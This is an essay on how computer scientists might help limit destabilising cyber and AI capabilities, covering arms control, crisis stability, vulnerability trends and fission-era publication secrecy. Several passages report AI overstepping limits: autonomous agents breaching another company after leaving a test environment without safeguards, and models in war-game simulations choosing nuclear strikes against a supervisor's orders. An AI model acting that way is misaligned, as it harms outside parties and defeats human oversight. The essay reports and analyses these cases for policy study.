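# The role of computer scientists in limiting destabilising cyber and AI developments

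## What makes a cyber or AI development destabilising

Computer scientists who work on security, cryptography and artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes make discoveries that change what states can do to one another. A way to break a widely used cipher, a program that finds flaws in other programs, or an AI model that can carry out a network intrusion on its own may make a conflict more likely, or worse once it starts. The researchers are often the first to know, and for a while may be the only ones. Like physicists and biologists before them, they have to decide what to do, which could mean keeping quiet, warning someone, refusing a contract or helping diplomats.

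A cyber or AI capability is destabilising if it gives states more reason to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race in peacetime. Most results in computing have no bearing on war, and many of the harmful ones matter more to criminals than to armed forces. The term "destabilising" comes from arms control, as does much of the vocabulary for dealing with the problem.

### Arms control, verification and confidence-building

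Arms control means agreed limits on developing, testing, deploying or using weapons, intended to make war less likely or less damaging. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys historical attempts and sorts them by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation treaties keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans, such as the one on cluster munitions, forbid states to build or stockpile a weapon but don't restrict the underlying technology. Limitation treaties cap the number of weapons, and other agreements govern only their use in war. Some restraint is tacit, with each state holding back as long as the other does. States mostly compete without limits, because agreements require trust, which is hardest to find between the fiercest competitors.

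*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why rivals would agree to limits. Schelling argued that war is not a zero-sum game, so two enemies can both gain by removing whatever makes it more likely. In Fujimoto and Benz's account of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built larger warheads, put more of them on each missile and improved their defences until deterrence became unstable. Treaties then limited or removed the most destabilising items. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

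Verification is the technical and legal means of checking that parties keep an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Specialists developed a detector that told them apart by their neutron signatures, with little disruption to operations. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that the openness to inspection that calms a rival may also reveal where one's own forces are weak.

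A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or data exchange, that lowers mistrust without limiting weapons. For example, one side might tell the other about an exercise in advance so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they point to confidence-building measures as a tool for the meantime.

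### Stability in a crisis and in an arms race

Crisis stability depends on whether states close to war believe they would do better to move first. In *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2023) uses the related term "strategic stability" for a condition in which nuclear-armed states refrain from using nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a new capability can upset this. Suppose that a state loses 10 if it strikes first, whatever the rival had planned. If it waits, it loses nothing if the rival holds back and 50 if the rival strikes, which happens with probability *p*. The expected loss from waiting is then 50*p*, so a state that aims only to minimise its expected loss strikes first when *p* exceeds 0.2.

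If the rival then acquires malware that could blind the state's air defences in the opening minutes of a war, the loss from being hit first rises from 50 to 100, and the threshold falls to 10/100, or 0.1. A government that puts the chance of attack at 0.15 would previously have waited, because the expected loss was 7.5 from waiting and 10 from striking. Now it strikes, because the expected loss from waiting has risen to 15, even though the rival's intentions have not changed.

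The threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck, so reducing the first loss lowers it just as increasing the second does. Cutting the 10 to 5 and leaving the 50 alone also gives 0.1. Events can also raise *p*. The rival can make the same calculation, and once it sees that its opponent has become quicker to strike, it raises its own estimate of being attacked, which gives it a reason to strike sooner. Real governments do not have a number for *p*, and the loss from striking first depends heavily on the retaliation, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

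Klare describes how a cyber operation could produce that effect between nuclear powers. During a crisis, one side breaks into the other's nuclear command, control and communications systems. The victim notices the interference, concludes that a pre-emptive nuclear strike has begun, and launches its weapons before it loses them. The intruder may not have meant to target nuclear systems. The major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on conventional forces can look like an attack on nuclear ones. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this arrangement "entanglement". The scenario is analysts' reasoning about an event that has never happened, and nobody knows how a government would interpret such an intrusion.

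The intrusion does not have to be deliberate either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another company, Hugging Face. The agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI meant them to stay in an isolated test environment, according to Carrier Management (2026). Fujimoto and Benz cite policy researcher Chris Meserole's warning that if a military AI system caused an accident that another state mistook for aggression, the two states would find it exceedingly hard to de-escalate. The state at fault might be unable to explain what its own system had done.

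Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. A capability undermines this stability if one side's acquiring it pushes the other to build more, or faster. Scharre and Lamberth note that a main motive for signing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to avoid a costly race in warships. AI may be more destabilising than warships in this respect. A chart published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists advantages that do not plateau among the features that set AI apart from nuclear weapons. A state that can already destroy its enemy after absorbing a first strike gains little from another hundred warheads, but a lead in AI might keep bringing benefits, leaving neither side an obvious point at which to stop.

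Defensive technology can be destabilising too. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-ballistic missile systems among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they could cause instability in a crisis. A state with good missile defences has less to fear from retaliation, and its rival knows this. The parallel with computer defence is loose, since a fix for a common operating system protects everyone who installs it, including the rival.

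### Flaws, research and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or a protocol that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day as long as those responsible for fixing it do not know about it. Its value as a weapon depends on secrecy, because it stops working once the maker learns of the flaw and users install the fix. Openness and security therefore conflict sharply, since a state cannot show an inspector its stock of zero-days without risking the loss of all of them.

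Security research is also clearly dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Most of the work is the same whether someone wants to repair a flaw or exploit it, since both require searching the code, finding the mistake and confirming that it is real. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic systems, is dual-use too, because researchers also use it to test how strong those systems are. It is at the centre of the December 2026 dispute over AI research on cryptography.

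A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Such a model can matter to a military even if nobody designed it as a weapon, because skill at programming carries over to finding flaws in programs. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which encode everything the model can do and are stored in a file that a thief can copy. Participants at a 2025 roundtable stressed that these weights can represent billions of dollars of research and development, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

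### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison compared the two technologies in their 2023 essay *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Fujimoto and Benz draw three differences from it.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies are driving AI development and competing to lead it. These companies face different risks and rewards from a state's, and may give too little weight to national interests. A treaty binds governments, so in an AI treaty they would be promising restraint on behalf of firms whose work they may not fully understand. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called this a lack of "translation capacity", with expertise concentrated in a few companies and much of the responsibility for managing the risk falling to public offices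 that are short of technical staff.

AI is also digital, whereas nuclear weapons need large plants and scarce materials, which satellites and inspectors can look for. But training a frontier model takes computing power on a scale that is hard to hide, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest computing power as something an agreement could measure. Kissinger and Allison are therefore only half right, for frontier models, to place AI's advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Their description fits much better once training is over. Participants at the roundtable worried about actors who could never train a frontier model themselves but could turn a stolen one into a weapon. An agreement might thus let inspectors detect a model's training but not its spread, and malware may have no stage of development large enough to detect.

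The third difference is speed. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, but AI changes so quickly during negotiations that an agreement may describe outdated technology by the time states sign it.

Civilian and military versions of the technology are also harder to tell apart than they are with missiles. A model that plans deliveries for a retailer may differ little from one that plans them for an army. Biological weapons have posed a similar problem, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capability, and the dual-use nature of the work. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

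Scharre and Lamberth draw a more limited conclusion from similar facts. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses are possible if the line is clear, states can comply, and each can tell whether the others do. They also find that agreement is easier when it needs few countries. An agreement on frontier AI would need fewer countries than one on most software, at least while the United States and China are the only two AI superpowers, as Kissinger and Allison describe them. Theft and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken that advantage.

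### The position in late 2026

At that 2025 roundtable, participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental. But on 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (*Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They recommended conventional measures to company boards: patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach.

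On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, followed with an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote of "a limited window" and asked governments to pay for the defence of hospitals, water utilities and other services that cannot afford it. Some signatories build the models behind these concerns, and others sell the defences. Axios noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* that the signatories had made no commitments and set no deadlines. Neither the agencies nor the companies proposed limits on what states build or use against each other.

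Monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which draws on the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), add up to about 109,300 newly recorded flaws for 2026 by 5 December, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November, and flaws rated high or critical made up a little under half of the total in both months. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

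More recorded flaws need not mean proportionally more danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) explains that changes in how organisations report also raise the count, and finding a flaw is a separate matter from fixing it. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4 per cent or so, but with a doubled total that still means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. The count also covers only published flaws, so it omits those that a government has found and kept secret, which would matter most in a crisis between states.

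### Where a researcher can act

Computer scientists can change the outcome at many points between the first idea for a project and a signed treaty. A researcher can often act alone at the early points, but the later ones depend on employers, officials and eventually states.

- Choosing a problem, and leaving some problems alone.
- Deciding what to publish and when, and whether an authority should see the paper first.
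- Telling the maker of a product about a flaw before telling the public.
- Deciding who may use a new model, and whether to release its weights.
- Refusing military work, or accepting it on conditions.
- Advising a government, or contradicting it in public when its technical claims are wrong.
- Talking with colleagues in a rival state when the two governments are not talking.
- Building the tools that inspectors would need to check an agreement.
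- Campaigning for limits, and for changes to laws that get in the way of security research.
- Helping to write a treaty, above all the definitions that settle which systems it covers.

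## Arguments for and against researchers taking part in arms control

Researchers who act at any of these points take a share in decisions that have mostly belonged to diplomats and armed forces. The argument that they should do so has three premises:

1. The people who build a technology see its dangers before anyone else does.
2. Only they can say which of its properties an inspector could measure, and therefore which limits states could enforce.
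3. Changing a design in the laboratory costs less than changing a system that armed forces already use.

If these hold, researchers should help to set limits on dangerous technology, and should begin while it is still in the laboratory.

The claim that delay makes limits harder to impose has the best support, because arms control usually starts late. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) explain that states usually identify a problem with a weapon, negotiate limits, and then impose them on industry and universities. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, but such early bans are rare. Talks at the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision,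 began in 2014, and in 2020 states still disagreed on a definition. At that time, according to the SIPRI report, no weapon in service combined lethal force with machine learning. Four years later, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that weapons in Ukraine had already attacked without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They warn that armed forces will find it much harder to return to lower levels of autonomy once such systems are in combat.

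The claim about measurement is only partly true. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing for AI comparable to the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break a neural network into components that people can understand, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Nobody but researchers is likely to solve this problem, which gives them a reason to work on it, but they cannot yet tell a negotiator what to measure.

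The weakest argument for researchers taking part is that builders see the dangers first. Builders know best what a system can do, but they can't tell from that what other people will want to do with it. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a SIPRI report, describes workshops at which doctoral students said that it took quite some imagination to think of harmful uses for their work. Companies with more at stake have also missed harmful uses. OpenAI tested its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for their ability to produce malware and misleading political content, then found people using them to advertise a dubious medical product and to role-play racist fantasies.

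### Fujimoto and Benz's position paper

Fujimoto and Benz made the fullest recent case for taking part in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but that its diplomacy and verification methods are unprepared for military AI. They also argue that the risks already apparent in military AI call for new diplomatic approaches and new tools. They conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research, together with experts in diplomacy. This conclusion is more modest than the paper's title, which refers to researchers helping to lead arms control itself.

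Much of the evidence for those risks comes from simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play a nation's military or foreign policy decision-maker. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no agreement would be enforceable between states that relied on such models. Role-play with models that their makers have since replaced is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it is a reason to test any model before it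 advises a commander.

Fujimoto and Benz cite a 1983 case in which a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and, against procedure, reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system would allow such disobedience. They suggest that each state has an interest in its adversary keeping humans in control, even if it does not trust those humans.

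The paper calls for research in three areas. The first is verification, starting with ways to monitor computing power. The second is cooperation between adversaries, including simulated negotiations and the study of "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share knowledge and ways of judging it. Fujimoto and Benz think AI models might eventually take part in these networks. The third is the gradual loss of human authority over military decisions. They want researchers to define how this could happen and to find the thresholds beyond which people could not recover that authority.

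Their interest in computing power depends on the hypothesis that it tracks specific dangers more closely in military systems than in AI generally. Figures in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' paper are evidence against this for autonomous weapons. The V-Bat, a drone capable of autonomous swarming, needs a processor rated at 100 trillion operations per second, while the American export controls of 2023 began at 4,800 trillion. A limit on computing power might therefore cover a large model that plans operations but miss the drone that carries them out.

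Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that their faith in arms control may be mistaken. Critics argue that inspection exposes a state's weaknesses, that a successful agreement can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power, and that treaties don't change conflicting interests. Fujimoto and Benz also concede that getting every major power to open its military AI to others looks impossible at present. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and that states should meanwhile proceed cautiously and keep talking. But urgency does not make an agreement more feasible, and they do not answer the point about the balance of power. All these objections are to arms control itself, and the paper does not discuss whether AI researchers are the right people to lead the work.

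### Autonomous weapons and the freedom of research

Fujimoto and Benz build on a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on superhuman AI. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. Machines still replace soldiers, so an attacking government loses fewer of its own people, suffers less political damage at home, and can start wars more often. A weaker opponent that can no longer deter an invasion by killing soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equal powers, small clashes become easier to start, and any of them may escalate. More capable weapons make these problems worse, so better engineering would not solve them. The argument is plausible, but it was largely a forecast in 2024, when by the paper's own account autonomous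 weapons were not yet central to any country's defence.

The paper recommends that governments not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. Governments should also agree on levels of autonomy, and on the level at which regulation begins, before deploying systems that cross it. They should disclose what their weapons can do and how much human supervision the weapons get, and give journalists and independent watchdogs access.

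AI researchers should resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons, because general models make it easier to build machines that operate without people nearby. Universities should examine military funding as carefully as many already examine industry funding. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not ask universities to give up military funding, and they regard much defence-funded research as harmless to academic freedom. Their paper does not cover cyber warfare, which they believe needs its own study.

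Researchers also want to protect their field. If machine learning becomes essential to national defence, governments may restrict who can study it, publish research on it or travel. The paper cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocketry programme. It argues that such restrictions would do little to stop the spread of autonomous weapons, because the software and expertise are already available worldwide.

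### Responsible research and innovation

The SIPRI authors propose a way for researchers to act before there is any treaty. Responsible research and innovation is an approach in which the people developing a technology try to anticipate its consequences, judge them with outsiders, and change the work accordingly. Boulanin and colleagues described it in 2020 as an "upstream" aspect of arms control, since it applies during research and development, which treaties may not reach. It asks different things of a laboratory, company or university at each stage:

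- Before and during a project, people from several disciplines consider possible outcomes, using expert discussion, scenarios or formal models. An ethics board reviews the work.
- In design, engineers set high standards for reliability and predictability, so that a failure is less likely to cause harm or an international incident.
- Before publication or sale, the developers may withhold an algorithm or training data, or add a remote switch that leaves the manufacturer some control. Staff who handle export controls share what they know with the ethics board.
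- To limit misuse by customers, the developers build restrictions into the product. The Chinese drone maker DJI, for example, programmed no-fly zones into its software.

The approach is voluntary, which Boulanin and colleagues count as a political advantage in their 2025 report. Governments and companies that would stay away from negotiations on a binding treaty may be willing to discuss good practice, and what they learn could later help negotiators. The drawback is that nobody enforces good practice. The report notes that DJI publicly opposes any military use of its drones, yet armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

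That report extends the approach to civilian AI, which may affect security through misuse, accidents or wider changes in society. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that criminals had used its Claude model to plan and carry out parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much to demand. The report also discusses broader effects that can occur without a malicious user, such as a lead in general-purpose AI shifting the balance of power between states.

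The report describes several options for academics between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can ask peer reviewers about misuse, consult their university's ethics staff, omit hazardous details, release a less capable version, or check that collaborators will keep sensitive material confidential. Researchers who had shown that a drug-discovery system could design toxic molecules published only the general logic of their experiment. The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs produced with the same three authors, gives practitioners basic knowledge for making such decisions.

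Few academics have much reason to take these steps. University review boards often wait for researchers to approach them, which junior researchers in particular may not do. Researchers are promoted for publishing and get no credit for caution. The 2025 report therefore recommends making responsible practice a criterion for promotion and teaching it in technical classes. It describes the same difficulty among companies as a collective action problem, because everyone benefits in the long run if all are careful, but each company gains by being first. The report concludes that governments must set minimum standards, which brings back some of the politics that the voluntary approach had avoided.

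### What researchers think of military work

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that their objections depended heavily on the kind of military work. Some 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid it themselves, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing.

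These answers record intentions, and people who say they would resign may not do so. The survey also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and a shift by OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are no longer reluctant to take military contracts, according to the 2025 report by Boulanin and colleagues. Researchers' opinions may have changed too. Still, the survey contradicts the idea that the field as a whole rejects military work.

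An Ipsos poll of 2020–2021, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, found that about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier research showing that such opposition varies between people and with circumstances.

Experts on AI and security worry more about political misuse of AI than about weapons. For a SIPRI paper, a small group from government, universities, civil society and industry rated their concern about different misuses from 0 to 5. Political uses such as deception and surveillance got the top score from 14 of 15 experts, cyberattacks from 9 of 15, and physical attacks from 1 of 14.

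### Expertise, credibility and bias

Knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk a country should accept, or what it should concede to a rival. Technical experts may also misjudge the danger. Boulanin and colleagues (2025) found that experts' assessments tended to reflect their own fields. AI researchers worried that models would make it easier to learn how to build biological weapons, whereas biosecurity experts pointed out that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical capability.

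Although this argument is a good reason not to leave the decisions to AI researchers, it does little to justify excluding them, because the biosecurity experts have blind spots too. Fujimoto and Benz want the two groups to work together, and advise AI researchers to study how arms control specialists think about deterrence, stability and verification. Working this way, researchers can explain what a limit would cover and how a state might evade it, and governments can decide whether the limit is worth having.

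Advocacy might also reduce the trust that makes researchers' advice useful. A government that sees a scientist as a campaigner may discount the scientist's findings, and a rival government has even more reason to. One remedy is to separate findings from recommendations, so that a reader who rejects the policy can still check the evidence. Staying out of politics offers limited protection, because the subject may become political anyway. In the 2024 American election, Donald Trump's campaign accused President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in its platform, of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the new administration revoked the order on taking office. This happened even though the order had a fairly technical aim, which was to encourage companies to work with the government on preventing misuse.

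There is more evidence for the objection about bias. Large AI companies argue that their technical expertise makes them best placed to write safety rules, which is much like the argument for involving researchers in arms control. The same companies prefer voluntary commitments, and they lobbied against legal requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Philanthropic funding can also influence what researchers work on. By some accounts, funders spent between $110 million and $130 million in 2024 on speculative existential risks from advanced AI, and critics say this drew researchers away from more immediate harms. Arms control advocates also have funders and employers. The European Union funded the 2025 SIPRI report, and Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, though they state that their views are their own.

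Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave very few people who understand the systems. The SIPRI paper instead favours government funding for independent testing, so that officials can check what companies tell them. Disclosing funding also helps, but it does not show which questions went unstudied because nobody funded them.

### Rivals who do not hold back

If researchers in open societies hold back while those elsewhere cannot or will not, their restraint may give a rival an advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for this. They report that by 2021 an estimated 48 universities and 45 enterprises in China were working on unmanned or autonomous undersea vehicles, under a national policy of combining civilian and military research. They call separate, well-funded civilian and military research a "significant luxury". They also concede that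 if an aggressive power refused all limits and developed weapons that nothing else could counter, building fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent might become necessary. But they argue that this outcome is far from certain, and that public and institutional opinion largely favours regulation.

The objection that restraint weakens a researcher's own country applies more to responsible research and innovation than to arms control agreements. An agreement binds both sides, so a researcher who helps to design one isn't asking a single country to disarm. A laboratory that withholds an algorithm acts alone, and a competitor may publish something similar a month later. The exception is restraint that also protects the country exercising it, as when a developer keeps a dangerous tool from criminals. The related claim that someone else will do the work anyway arises mainly when researchers refuse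 military contracts.

European governments already take the objection more seriously. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany has begun to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some of its universities out of military research. The European Commission has also proposed admitting dual-use projects to its next research programme, which is due to start in 2028.

### The nuclear analogy

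Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for relying on nuclear arms control as an analogy. They argue that military AI poses dangers on a comparable, existential scale, that nuclear treaties provide the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to follow. They accept that no analogy is perfect and say they put clarity ahead of precision.

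Experts disagree about the scale of the danger, and the familiarity of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons makes it useful for teaching but does not show that it is accurate. The historical record is the strongest of the three arguments for the comparison, but it mainly shows that enemies can cooperate when they have something physical to inspect. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has one purpose, AI has many military uses, and only some of them are destabilising. Boulanin and colleagues argued in 2020 that states would have to consider the risks one application at a time.

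Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may also harm the researchers the comparison is meant to recruit. During the Cold War, governments restricted nuclear scientists' travel and stopped them from publishing on some subjects. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if people keep equating AI with nuclear weapons, governments may treat machine learning researchers the same way. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Simmons-Edler paper at length but do not address this warning when they defend the analogy.

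## Holding back a discovery in physics and biology

Some nuclear scientists tried to restrict publication themselves before governments did. Voluntary withholding means that researchers keep a result out of print because of what others might do with it. They may hold back a whole paper or only the details needed to repeat the work. They can also stop experimenting, so that there is nothing to publish.

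A result stays secret only if everyone who has it or could soon get it agrees to withhold it, because a single publication reveals it to all. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 95 per cent chance of keeping silent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is about 77 per cent for five groups and about 8 per cent for fifty. In practice, groups also watch each other, and one that expects a competitor to publish has little reason to wait, since it would lose the credit and the secret would get out anyway. Secrecy also ends if someone who has never heard of the agreement makes the same discovery and publishes it.

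Someone must also decide which results are dangerous and when it is safe to release them. Physicists and biologists have made these decisions in different ways.

### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1945 would petition against using the atomic bomb, feared such a weapon years before anyone knew how to make one. By 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then.

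The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger more concrete. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, any neutrons released may split other nuclei. This chain reaction grows if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. At an average of 1.1 it grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations, and at 0.9 it dies out. Whether the reaction could sustain itself therefore depended on how many neutrons each fission released. If the number was two, half of them would have to cause another fission. At the true value of about 2.5, 40 per cent would be enough.

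On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He said physicists might need to keep such results secret and he would cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission research but not secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March his group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

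The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to wait. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When he saw the French paper, he concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought American silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones.

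At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, which would establish who had discovered what first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to help, although he doubted both that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

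Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues strongly doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also learned of an American news release announcing neutrons from uranium. Those were delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, but a later release wrongly equated the two discoveries. The Columbia group then gave up and published too.

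On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the authorities in two separate letters. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort nearly succeeded but "failed disastrously". Even if it had succeeded, the secret might not have lasted long, because Germans had discovered fission and other laboratories could eventually have counted the neutrons. Silence in April 1939 would probably have delayed the first government programmes by months.

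### The American review committee

Szilard next tried to get the US government to impose secrecy. At an April 1940 meeting of the government's uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a finished doctoral thesis. He knew that withholding work could harm the careers of people without a reputation, so he proposed a fund to compensate them.

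The most consequential result they withheld concerned graphite. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions, and the moderator must absorb very few of them. Anderson and Fermi found that graphite absorbed almost none. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had decided in favour of publishing a year earlier, now asked him to keep the result secret, and Fermi complied.

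Individual persuasion had a weakness, since researchers can't hold back a result if they don't know that it is dangerous. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their discovery of neptunium without seeing how it related to fission. Neptunium was the first step towards plutonium, and Szilard had just persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper predicting the remaining steps.

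Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, solved this problem by asking journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before printing it. Physicists commented on the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones for publication, and circulated the others to a small number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and credit for their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, and the government had no part in it. France was falling to Germany at the time. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis".

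The secrecy continued after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that the army wished to relax the restrictions and release useful results where this would not endanger national security.

### What secrecy gained and what it gave away

German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake, which is the best evidence that the silence mattered. But the mistake about carbon was not the only reason they failed. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recalls that Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum when Germany's armaments minister asked him in 1942 what a bomb project would need. The silence also misled allies. French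 scientists who fled to Britain favoured deuterium, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as unpromising.

Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995). The evidence is thin that this letter was the origin of the Soviet bomb, as writers often claim. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the museum's biography, *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies had already delivered a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941. Stalin ordered research to resume in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

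The missing papers did not hide the underlying physics either. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had wondered whether to publish his method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He published it, and two Soviet physicists used it in an unpublished 1941 paper to calculate a critical mass of about 10 kilograms. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) estimate in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that intelligence saved about a year. They work at the institute that ran the Soviet project, which may incline them towards a low figure.

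The use of the atomic bomb in August 1945 revealed the most important fact about it, that it worked. The US government then released an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. According to the New York Review, it was among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

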